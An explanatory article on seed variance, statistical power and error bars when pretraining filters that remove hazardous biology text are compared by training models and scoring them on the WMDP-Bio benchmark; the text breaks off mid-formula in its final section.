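# Seed variance and statistical power when comparing pretraining data filters by training models

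## What is compared when a filter is judged by training a model on its output?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of its training. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, across hundreds of billions of tokens of text. A pretraining data filter is a program that removes part of this text before training. A hazard filter removes text on a subject that could help someone do serious harm, such as the engineering of viruses, on the theory that a model trained without that text will lack the knowledge.

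Such filters differ in method and strictness. The most direct way to choose between two of them is to train a model on the output of each and give both models the same test on the hazardous subject. However, even two models trained on exactly the same text score differently, because training starts from random weights and takes the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. A run is one complete training of a model from random initial weights. The seed standard deviation, which some papers call "seed variance", is the standard deviation of scores among runs that differ only in their seed. If it is about as large as the difference in scores between two good filters, one run of each can easily rank them in the wrong order. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists, and it can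 be very low with one run per filter.

### Why classification errors are not enough

A filter can be graded by running it on documents with known labels, which takes far less compute than training a model on its output. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) did this for a blocklist used to filter out hazardous biology. The blocklist contains 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from biology papers. The strict version of the filter removes any document containing two or more of these terms. The milder version sends those documents to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise hazardous biology, and removes only the ones the classifier also flags. On the labelled documents, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the hazardous ones (its recall), but only 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision).

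These figures depend on which documents are in the test set. When the test set also included ordinary web pages labelled by a language model, the precision of the same blocklist fell to 44%. Nearly all the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, whereas the text that filters are applied to in practice includes lecture notes, news and exam questions.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that a classifier learns to find text *about* a subject, while the developer wants to remove the text that makes a model *good at* it. These overlap only partly. The paper's example is GPT-2, which was trained on English documents and picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in them. A document filter that looked for French text would have passed most of those documents.

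Their own experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and compared a filter that drops whole documents with one that drops single tokens. The document classifier had the higher F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on its own test labels, 0.94 against the token classifier's 0.89. Yet for the same loss of medical ability, the models trained on token-filtered text kept more of their ability in biology. The two F1 scores can't be compared directly because one counts documents and the other counts tokens, so only the trained models gave a common measure of the two filters.

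Classification errors still help predict how well a filter will work. Rathi and Radford found that better classifiers made better filters, and that randomly flipping even a small share of the labels weakened a filter considerably. A developer can reasonably discard bad filters on classification scores alone, but has to train models to rank the good ones and to measure how much each filter reduces general ability. For example, the strict blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless, but the model's general knowledge barely declined, a smaller loss than the blocklist's precision of 44% or 58% would suggest.

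### The basic experiment

The developer trains a baseline model on the unfiltered text and one model on the output of each filter variant, which is a version of the filter with its own method and strictness. All the models have the same architecture, training settings and token budget, and the developer evaluates them all on the same tests.

In the O'Brien study, each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. The last 50 billion were used for annealing, a short final stage on selected data with a renewed learning rate. Half the text in this stage was scientific or instructional. The main comparison was between the baseline and two filter variants, one strict in both stages and the other strict in the first stage and mild in the second. An appendix adds the other two combinations of strict and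 mild filtering.

Filtering removes text, so the filtered runs repeated a little of what was left to reach the same 550 billion tokens. Otherwise the filtered models would have had less training, which alone could have lowered their hazard scores. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of whether good behaviour can begin in pretraining, uses the same design, with an unfiltered run and a run without harmful documents at both 1.7 and 3 billion parameters.

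EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group that led the O'Brien study, argues that identical settings allow causal claims about filtering. That is right as far as systematic differences go: only the data differ. Luck remains, however. Write the score of a run as

score = true score of the variant + seed deviation,

where the true score is the average over endlessly many runs on the same data with different seeds, and the seed deviation is the amount by which this particular run happened to land above or below it. Subtract one run from another and the result is the true difference plus the difference between two pieces of luck. (A test with a finite number of questions adds an error of its own.) *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, which is the shorter training that follows pretraining, has a candid account of how easily researchers overlook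 this. Its team had been concluding that one recipe was worse than another from one score each. That takes for granted that a second run of the same recipe would return the same score, and they had never checked.

### The hazard tests

The usual exam is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). It has four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so guessing earns 25% on average (the chance level). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce. It has 4,157 questions in one copy and 3,668 in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. Filter studies mostly use the biology part, WMDP-Bio, which had 1,273 questions when O'Brien and colleagues used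 it.

A public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous, so the questions are a proxy, covering knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of the hazardous kind. Li and colleagues checked this proxy against 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after a treatment that suppressed hazardous knowledge. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the knowledge that misuse would need, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help with misuse, since a model can know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan.

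A model can also do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the four options without the question. This is a serious flaw for a study of filters, because no filter can remove a model's ability to guess the likely answer. In response, they built two subsets of the benchmark.

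*Robust MCQA* ("multiple-choice question answering") leaves out the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, and keeps the other 868. The unfiltered baseline scored 53% on the full test, 73% on the 405 discarded questions and 43% on the 868 kept.

*Verified Cloze* uses cloze scoring, which drops the lettered options from the prompt. The evaluator gives the model the question followed by one answer at a time, records the probability the model assigns to the text of that answer, and corrects for length. The question counts as right if the true answer has the highest corrected probability. Because the model can't compare the options, *Verified Cloze* removes the 197 questions that depend on seeing them all ("all of the above", for instance), leaving 1,076.

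Both subsets measure knowledge better than the full test, but they are shorter. On Robust MCQA, one percentage point is fewer than nine questions. The hazard score is the score on such a test, whichever subset is used, and a filter should lower it.

A filter that lowered the hazard score by making the model worse at everything would be useless, so researchers also run the same models on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU, an exam covering 57 school and university subjects, but removed the four closest to hazardous biology. They added tests of everyday reasoning and reading, and scored high-school and college biology separately to check whether the models still learned harmless biology.

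### What one run costs

The cost of training follows from two numbers, the parameters *P* and the training tokens *D*. The textbook estimate is 6*PD* floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32*PD* on their own system, mainly because they saved memory by computing some things twice. One run therefore took

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.50 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations.

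That is about 15,600 hours on one Nvidia H100, a leading data-centre chip of the time, or five days on a cluster of 128. The contract covering all the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000.

The most elaborate version of the filter used 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, including the preparation of the classifier's training data, which is less than 1% of a training run. Judging a filter by training a model therefore takes about 120 times as much computation as making and applying the filter. Training an old variant with a second seed takes exactly as much computation as training a new variant once, and most teams train the new variant. O'Brien and colleagues trained their baseline only until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, to save the remaining compute for filtering experiments, and released one model per variant.

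Other studies also rely on single training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a study of training on artificial data before real text, gives compute as the reason for single runs in its main experiments. The runs at 3 billion parameters alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. It repeated only the configuration most important to its conclusions. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each to study the effect of random choices. This took 23,000 GPU hours, and they considered it too compute-intensive to repeat at large scale. Twenty runs of the O'Brien model would take more than 300,000 GPU hours.

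### Two filters, one point apart

Suppose filter A has a true hazard score of 34% and filter B has one of 35%, so A is better by one point. The developer can't observe these true scores, and instead trains one model per filter and sees each model's measured score.

The **standard deviation** measures how far results typically lie from their average. Suppose that it is 0.8 points for both filters (measured values vary with the test and the model) and that the scores follow a bell curve. About two thirds of runs with filter A will then score between 33.2% and 34.8%, and the same share of runs with filter B will score in an overlapping range, between 34.2% and 35.8%.

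The developer compares the filters by the gap between their scores, B's minus A's, which averages 1 point. Both runs vary by chance, so the gap has a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 points, larger than the 0.8 points for a single run. The worse filter looks better when the gap is negative, which means it is more than 1/1.13 ≈ 0.88 standard deviations below its average. If the gap is normally distributed, this happens 19% of the time, and the developer would pick the wrong filter.

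The **standard error** is the standard deviation of an estimate, such as an average over several runs. For the average of *n* runs it is 0.8/√*n*, so four runs per filter reduce it to 0.4 points. The standard error of the gap then falls to 0.57, and the chance of picking the wrong filter falls to about 4%. This takes eight runs instead of two, or about 125,000 GPU hours instead of 31,000 for models like those in the O'Brien study.

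A **confidence interval** is a range computed so that, over repeated experiments, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. When the standard error is known, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 2.2 points here with one run per filter. Even if the developer observes a gap of exactly 1 point, the interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2, so B might be the better filter, or A might be better by three points. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it assumes the developer knows that the seed standard deviation is 0.8, which can't be estimated from one run per filter.

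**Power** is the probability of detecting a real difference, and it depends on the rule for claiming one. The common rule is to claim a difference only when the 95% interval excludes zero, which here requires an observed gap of more than 2.2 points in either direction. If the true gap is 1 point, that happens in 14% of experiments, whereas researchers who plan for power usually aim for 80%. Any observed gap that passes the rule is more than twice the size of the true one, so developers who find a difference will overstate it. The other 86% of experiments will show no significant difference between A and B, and readers who take that to mean the filters are equally good will be wrong.

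## Why do identical runs score differently, and by how much?

In the example of two filters one point apart, the developer picked the wrong one 19% of the time, assuming a seed standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the standard deviation were 0.2 points, one run per filter would almost always rank the two correctly. At 2 points, the developer would pick the wrong one 36% of the time. Several teams have measured seed variation by training the same model many times. Their results range from 0.12 points to about 3, depending mostly on which test they used and how they reported the spread.

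### Where the difference comes from

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, each of which lowers the prediction error on one batch of text passages. Many settings of the weights predict text about equally well, and the starting point affects which one a run reaches. Two runs can therefore end with almost the same accuracy but answer different questions correctly.

A new seed changes many of a model's individual answers, but most of the changes cancel out in the total score. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers fifty runs on the same 300 billion tokens of English text, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measures agreement between the models' multiple-choice answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.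 Between models that differed only in their seed, kappa reached about 0.5 within the first tenth of training and stayed there. Accuracy was nearly the same for most seeds.

The order of the data matters too. In the *PolyPythias* runs, the seed determined which documents went into each batch of about 2.1 million tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens). The learning rate, which scales the weight updates, rises during a short warm-up and then falls slowly. A document that arrives near the peak therefore changes the weights more than one that arrives near the end, but later batches have more time to overwrite what the model learned from it. This probably matters most for facts that appear in only a few documents, which include whatever remains of a hazardous subject after filtering.

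Even two runs with the same seed can differ because of the hardware. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the last digit of a sum can depend on the order of addition. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one execution to the next. The first discrepancy is tiny, but each update starts from the weights the previous one left, so the discrepancies grow over a hundred thousand updates. Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, but this usually slows training. Experiments that repeat a run with new seeds include this variation in the spread they measure, but they don't separate it from other sources.

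Finally, the score depends on when training stops. Each batch shifts the weights slightly towards fitting its own contents, so the score varies from one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during the run) to the next. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, Heineman and colleagues found a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models.

Changes of that size can reverse a conclusion. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* estimated the gain from a warm-up on artificial data in twelve settings, using both the final checkpoint and the average of six checkpoints over the second half of training. For an average of ten general tests, the two estimates differed by 0.54 points and always had the same sign. For a test of grammar, they differed by 1.5 points and had opposite signs in six of the twelve settings. One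 model gained 2.9 points at its last checkpoint but lost 0.3 points on average over the six.

Stopping a run when its score passes a threshold, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their baseline at 50% on WMDP-Bio, makes this slightly worse. The run tends to stop when its score happens to be high, so the rule tends to overstate the baseline's score.

### What a filter adds

Researchers who compare filters can't hold the data order fixed, because the filter changes the data. This is possible when comparing model designs. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models to compare designs, using the same seed and the same tokens in the same order for all models of the same size.

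Suppose the training program shuffles the documents and packs them end to end into sequences of 2,048 tokens. If the filter removes the fortieth document, which is 900 tokens long, all later text moves 900 tokens earlier, and the later sequences begin and end in different places. Each further removal adds to the shift. The strict blocklist in the O'Brien study removed 8.42% of the documents. If those were of average length, the filtered run would, after 100 billion tokens, have reached text that the unfiltered run won't reach until about token 109 billion. With batches of 2.1 million tokens, that is a gap of more than 4,000 batches.

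That is the milder case, in which the program shuffles before filtering. If it filters first, the same seed usually produces a completely different order, because the list to shuffle has a different length. Van der Wal and colleagues describe a related effect in GPT-NeoX, the training software they used. It shuffles documents before packing them, so changing the seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore use the term "batch composition" rather than data order.

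Replacing each removed document with a harmless one of the same length would keep the rest of the text in place, but the two runs would still differ from the first update. A batch of 2.1 million tokens contains around 2,000 documents if each has about 1,000 tokens, so a filter that replaces 8.42% of them changes about 170 per batch. After the first update, even an identical passage would act on different weights. Two filter variants that remove nearly the same documents would match for longer, but they too would diverge at the first batch in which their choices differ.

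Giving two filter variants the same seed therefore guarantees only that they start from the same weights. Everything else the seed is meant to control still differs, so the gap between their scores includes chance variation from data order as well as the effect of the filters.

### Experiments that change one thing at a time

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared model designs whose scores differed by a point or two, using models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a scale that university groups can afford. To check whether such differences were meaningful, the study trained one model with eight different seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), 3 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and 1 to 3 points on most other tests. The variation was larger on tests in which the model has to write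 out its answer, reaching 8 and 9 points on two of them.

An anonymous reviewer then suggested fixing the data order and changing only the initial weights. The swings remained about as large, so different initial weights are enough to produce a substantial spread. Data order may still contribute, though. If the two sources contributed equally and independently, fixing one would reduce the standard deviation by 29%, which would be hard to detect because a standard deviation estimated from eight runs is uncertain by about 27%.

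Heineman and colleagues ran the more balanced experiment, with ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. They evaluated these models on a range of benchmarks. They also measured each benchmark's noise within a run, as the standard deviation of its score over the last checkpoints divided by its average score. This within-run noise accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in sensitivity to initial weights and 86% of the differences in sensitivity to data order.

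Some tests are noisy whatever the source of the noise, and others are steady. This can help a developer choose a hazard test, and it suggests that checkpoints could be used to estimate seed noise with little compute. But a high correlation across benchmarks between checkpoint noise and seed noise doesn't establish that the two are equally large in points. A test could move by 0.4 points between checkpoints and 0.9 points between seeds, and every other test could show the same ratio.

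The warm-up experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* also show the effect of changing only the starting weights, though this wasn't their purpose. As a control, some models began with 500 steps on ordinary text from the same collection, then trained on the same data as the models without a warm-up. As expected, this hardly changed the ten-test average. Averaged over four mixtures of training data, the change was −0.2 points at 500 million parameters, +0.4 at 1 billion and +0.2 at 3 billion.

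Scores on single tests moved much more. With one of the mixtures at 3 billion parameters, the control model gained 1.9 points on a science test and lost 1.7 on a test of cause and effect. The control is an imperfect measure of luck because its models trained on about 5% more text, but so little extra training is unlikely to make a model better at one test and worse at another.

### Measured standard deviations

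*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest repeated experiment, in which ten models of 7 billion parameters were each trained on 210 billion tokens. The runs used the same settings and the same data in the same order, and differed only in their initial weights. The team computed the standard deviation across the ten runs at each of 21 checkpoints, then averaged the 21 values. The average standard deviation was 0.80 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.57 on MMLU and 0.22 on MMLU with cloze scoring. The models are close in size to those in the O'Brien study, and the setting is the nearest published match to a filter comparison, except that the data order was fixed.

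*ReScraper* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning web text, is smaller in scale but closer in purpose, since it repeated runs on two cleaned versions of the training data. It trained models of 400 million parameters with five seeds on each version. On Core, a combined benchmark score, the first version averaged 15.39 points with a standard deviation of 0.39, and the second averaged 14.16 with a standard deviation of 0.36. (The study gives the scores as fractions of 1.) The worst run on the first version scored 14.83 and the best run on the second scored 14.55, so the two groups didn't overlap. With a gap of 1.2 points and these standard deviations, a single pair of runs ranks the versions wrongly about 1% of the time, so one run of each would have been enough. The two standard deviations were also similar, which matters to a developer who has measured the spread for one filter and wants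 to assume the same value for the next.

*Physics of Language Models* reports swings across its eight seeds rather than standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest of eight runs averages 2.85 standard deviations. A 4-point swing then corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points, and a 3-point swing to roughly 1.1.

| Study | Model and training tokens | Runs | What changed between runs | Test | Seed standard deviation (points) |
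|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReScraper* | 400M parameters | 5 on each of two collections | Seed | Core (combined score) | 0.39 and 0.36 |
| Allen-Zhu (2025) | 1.3B, 100B tokens | 8 | Initial weights and data order | LAMBADA | about 1.4, converted |
| Allen-Zhu (2025) | 1.3B, 100B tokens | 8 | Initial weights and data order | BoolQ | about 1.1, converted |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | 3B, 21B tokens | 3 | Initial weights and data order | Average of ten tests | 0.25 |
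| Madaan and colleagues | 7B, 210B tokens | 10 | Initial weights only | ARC-Challenge | 0.80 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7B, 210B tokens | 10 | Initial weights only | MMLU | 0.57 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7B, 210B tokens | 10 | Initial weights only | MMLU, cloze scoring | 0.22 |

The standard deviation for the model with 3 billion parameters comes from three seeds, which averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. Each score is also an average over six checkpoints, which removes some of the noise that a final checkpoint would show.

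### Why the length of the test matters

Much of the variation in the table follows from the number of questions. Take a test with *N* questions, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a run with a random seed answers question *i* correctly. The score is the average of *N* right-or-wrong results, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) across seeds is

SD² = (1/*N*²) × [ Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + Σ *c*ᵢⱼ ],

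where the first sum runs over all questions and the second over all ordered pairs of different questions. The term *c*ᵢⱼ is the covariance of questions *i* and *j*, which is positive when a run that gets one right is more likely to get the other right.

A question adds nothing to the first sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong, and it adds the most, 0.25, if half the runs get it right. If all questions were equally difficult and independent, the standard deviation would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the average score. For ARC-Challenge, with 1,165 questions and an average score of 39.7%, that is 1.4 points. Real questions differ in difficulty, and runs agree on the easy and very hard ones, so the first sum alone always gives a smaller standard deviation than this. A measured standard deviation above this value means that results on different questions are positively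 correlated across runs.

The table below compares tests using the ten runs of Madaan and colleagues. Its last column applies the formula for equal, independent questions to the average scores.

| Test | Questions | Average score (%) | Seed SD, averaged over training | Seed SD at the last checkpoint | SD if questions were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 2.04 | 4.1 |
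| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| SIQA | 1,954 | 46.7 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, cloze scoring | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| AGIEval | 2,546 | 23.4 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.4 |

In the first six rows the models scored well above chance, and the seed standard deviation averaged over training is about half the value in the last column. Shorter tests have a larger spread, about 2 points with 100 questions and about 0.2 with 14,000. AGIEval and ordinary MMLU are exceptions. Their scores were near chance, and their spread was at least as large as the formula's value, even though MMLU is one of the longest tests in the set. Scores on the same 14,042 MMLU questions varied far less with cloze scoring, so the number of questions can't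 fully explain the spread.

Scores on tests with written answers also vary more than the formula predicts. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks with 6,511 questions, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.56 points, but the measured value averaged 0.87. The covariances must therefore be large, meaning that some runs were better than others at whole groups of questions. A model that has learned to follow a task's format, for instance, does better on all of that task's questions.

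### Small to some, large to others

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language modelling is "largely stable" across seeds. In the eight-seed study, Allen-Zhu concludes that most differences between model designs at that scale are statistically meaningless. These conclusions are compatible, and they differ mostly for reasons other than the amount of noise.

Estimates of the variation between identical runs differ partly because researchers report the spread in different ways. On ARC-Challenge, Madaan's ten runs had a standard deviation of 0.87 points at the last checkpoint. The expected gap between the best and worst of ten runs is 3.1 standard deviations, or 2.7 points here, which is roughly the same variation as the swings of 2 to 4 points that Allen-Zhu warns of.

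Scores averaged over ten tests vary much less between seeds than scores on a single test, because deviations on different tests partly cancel. Two of the three seeds of the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3 and 54.0 over the ten tests, a difference of 0.3 points. The same two seeds scored 33.7 and 33.0 on reading comprehension, 75.9 and 74.9 on science questions, and 73.3 and 71.7 on cause and effect. On elementary science facts, the second seed led by 33.4 to 32.0. A hazard score comes from a single test, usually with about a thousand questions, so the larger single-test differences apply to it.

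Whether seed variance matters depends most on the size of the effect under study. *PolyPythias* examines whether models from 14 million to 410 million parameters improve along the same path as they train, and seeds agree very well on that question. A developer choosing between two filters that differ by one point is looking for a much smaller effect, and a standard deviation of 0.8 points is large beside it. Madaan's team calls the spread small because they compare it with the 95% confidence interval from using a finite number of test questions, which was ±2.74 points on ARC-Challenge. The two numbers measure different things, so neither replaces the other.

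*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found the opposite, with differences between training runs roughly twice the ±3.4 points that a test of 1,000 questions implies. The runs used the same data, recipe and test, and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of a small set of added weights. The model always wrote its most probable answer, so the evaluation added no variation. But this was fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining and can depend heavily on a few early steps. The result is a good reason for developers to repeat any fine-tuning that comes after filtering, but it is weak evidence about how much pretraining runs vary.

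### Runs that go wrong

The calculations so far assume that scores follow a bell curve, but two of the fifty runs in *PolyPythias* don't fit one. Van der Wal and colleagues looked at every model's final scores on four tests where all sizes beat chance, and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. They found only two, both with 410 million parameters. These were also the only runs with spikes in their training loss, which are sudden jumps in prediction error.

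The team also tried to predict the failures. They described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early and skipped the next, long before their test scores dropped. When the scores dropped, the runs fell back to an earlier state. These early signs didn't give a usable warning, because the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) to predict the final score reliably.

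In filter comparisons, a failed training run is more misleading than an ordinary unlucky one because it shifts the result in the direction the developer hopes for. A model that has learned everything badly also scores low on hazardous biology, which makes its filter look very effective. The general tests would usually reveal the failure, as would the loss curve.

Two bad runs out of fifty is a rate of 4%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. If 4% held for larger models, a study that trained a baseline and four filter variants once each would have an 18% chance of at least one bad run. The rate may well be lower for larger models, because their developers watch for loss spikes and adjust their recipes to avoid them.

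### Does the spread shrink with scale?

If larger models varied less between seeds, developers could worry about seeds only in small experiments. *ReScraper* measured its seed spread only at its smallest size because pretraining is expensive, and describes this as common practice. This is reasonable if the spread at 400 million parameters is at least as large as at 7 billion, but otherwise it is misleading.

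The most encouraging evidence comes from the 64 runs that Allen-Zhu reported in 2026. They tested Canon layers, an addition to the standard model design that passes information directly between neighbouring tokens. In the earlier experiments, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, seed noise had hidden most of the benefit. With 1 to 2 trillion tokens and 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, the worst model with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 tests than the best model without them in each of four settings. The gain at the best settings was 0.8 to 1.5 points.

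The experiment can't show that noise had fallen. The benefit may have grown with training while the noise stayed the same, and the average of 13 tests is steadier than the single tests that had fluctuated so much before. A run with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens took about 40,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $100,000, so the study tried different learning rates but didn't repeat seeds. It therefore didn't measure the spread between seeds at that scale.

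Other results give little sign of a decline. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between their ten runs stayed roughly constant as the models improved from 10 to 210 billion tokens, and they suggest that their estimates may carry over to longer training. The model with 7 billion parameters also looks no steadier than the one with 1.3 billion. Allen-Zhu's swings of 1 to 3 points on most tests convert to standard deviations of about 0.35 to 1.05, which includes Madaan's values for tests of 1,000 to 2,000 questions. This comparison is loose because the data and the list of tests differ, but a large reduction should still have been visible across a fivefold increase in size. Both failed runs in *PolyPythias* were also at its largest size.

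The spread does shrink as a model approaches a perfect score, because fewer questions remain in doubt and *p*(1 − *p*) in the formula above falls. A model that gets 90% of 868 questions right has at most about 60% of the spread of one that gets 43% right, if everything else is equal. Much larger models will therefore tend to score more consistently on tests they have nearly mastered. This doesn't help when comparing filters, because hazard scores between 30% and 50% are in the range where the spread is close to its maximum.

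### What to expect on a hazard test

These experiments measured general knowledge, reasoning and reading, not hazardous knowledge. The O'Brien study released only one model per filter variant, which isn't enough to estimate seed variance. A developer who wants a seed standard deviation for WMDP-Bio therefore has to borrow one from another benchmark. ARC-Challenge is the closest in size, with 1,165 questions to WMDP-Bio's 1,273. Both are four-option science tests, and an unfiltered 7-billion-parameter model scores similarly on them, well above chance and far from perfect.

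The borrowed value can be adjusted for the length of each version of the test. On the three multiple-choice tests in Madaan's set with between 1,000 and 2,000 questions, the seed standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.61 times what it would be if the questions were independent and equally difficult. Those ratios give a seed standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the 868 questions of Robust MCQA at the baseline's score of 43%. They give about 0.6 to 0.9 points for both the 1,076 questions of Verified Cloze at a score of 35% and the full WMDP-Bio at the baseline's 53%. The assumed 0.8 points is within all three ranges.

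The true values could easily be higher. Madaan's team held the data order fixed, which a filter comparison can't do. If data order contributed as much as initial weights and the two were independent, 0.87 points on ARC-Challenge would become 1.2. WMDP-Bio's questions also all concern one subject, while ARC-Challenge covers school science broadly. A run that learns more virology than an otherwise identical run will probably gain on many of these questions together, and this kind of covariance raised the spread on BIG-Bench Hard. Filtering may strengthen the effect, because what the model still learns about the subject depends on the few documents the filter missed. A strongly filtered model may also score near chance, where the spread on AGIEval and MMLU was 0.9 to 1.5 times the formula's value. On Robust MCQA that would be 1.4 to 2.3 points.

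Cloze scoring, by contrast, reduced the spread in the one case that Madaan's team measured, from 0.57 to 0.22 points on MMLU. Scores on the standard version of MMLU were at chance, though, so part of that reduction reflects an unusually noisy starting point.

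## Which error bar answers which question?

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT for *The MultiBERTs* (2021), changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. On top of each copy they trained small coreference systems, which identify the person a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias as the correlation between a system's choices and the actual gender balance of each occupation. The copy with seed 0 scored 0.37, and the copy with seed 1, which had stood out in earlier results, scored 0.57. A significance test gave p = 0.009, so a gap at least this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the two copies were equally biased.

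The test result was correct for those two models. But both came from the same recipe, so the gap can't be evidence that one recipe produces more bias than another. Sellam and colleagues call an individual model an artifact and the recipe behind it a procedure. The procedure includes the architecture, the training data and the initialisation scheme, so a data filter is part of it. A developer who trains one model per filter wants to compare the procedures but has only one artifact from each.

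### What each error bar repeats

An error bar estimates how far a result would move if someone repeated part of the experiment, so its meaning depends on which part.

Question-sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from testing on a finite set of questions. It estimates how much one trained model's score would change on a different set of questions of the same kind, so it supports a claim about that model. It takes the least compute of any error bar because researchers can calculate it from a single training run.

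The seed standard deviation estimates how much the score would change if the developer trained again on the same filtered text. It supports a claim about the filter, and computing it requires at least two runs. Heineman and colleagues first average the last few checkpoints of each run, so that the standard deviation reflects differences between runs more than the point at which each run stopped.

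The spread across repeated evaluations estimates how much the score would change if the same model were tested again in the same way, so it supports a claim that the test procedure is repeatable. This spread is practically zero for a hazard test that compares the probabilities of the four options. It matters when the model generates its answers with some randomness, or when the evaluation is an attack. For example, a developer might fine-tune a filtered model on biology papers to see whether the hazardous knowledge comes back. Five such attacks on one model, each with its own seed, show how reliably the attack works on that model, but not how well it would work on a second model trained with the same filter.

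| What the researcher repeats | What stays the same | What the error bar supports |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of questions | The trained model | A claim about this model |
| The training run | The filter and the questions | A claim about this filter |
| The evaluation or attack | The trained model and the questions | A claim about this test procedure |

Papers often use the same words for repeated training and repeated evaluation. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred language models, the appendix on "run-to-run variance" uses "run" to mean a fresh evaluation of a finished model. Almost 90% of its results varied by less than 1 point, though the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points on a test with only 100 questions. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the two kinds of variation separately. Evaluating fixed checkpoints with three sampling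 seeds gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, and training three times gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

A result can be consistent across repeated evaluations and still provide little evidence about variation between training runs. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of generating answers with five decoding seeds, and the new method won all five times, by 2.06 points on average. All five comparisons used the same 600 questions, and the paper warns that the spread across decoding seeds is not a significance threshold. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that read images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across its repeated evaluations. It says these are no basis for judging whether two models differ, because they leave out variation from the choice of questions. They also leave out variation between training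 runs.

### Two models on 1,000 questions

Suppose two models trained on differently filtered data take a test with 1,000 questions. Model A gets 35% right and model B gets 33%, so filter A looks better by 2 points.

The **binomial standard error** gives the question-sampling error of one score. If *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of questions, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

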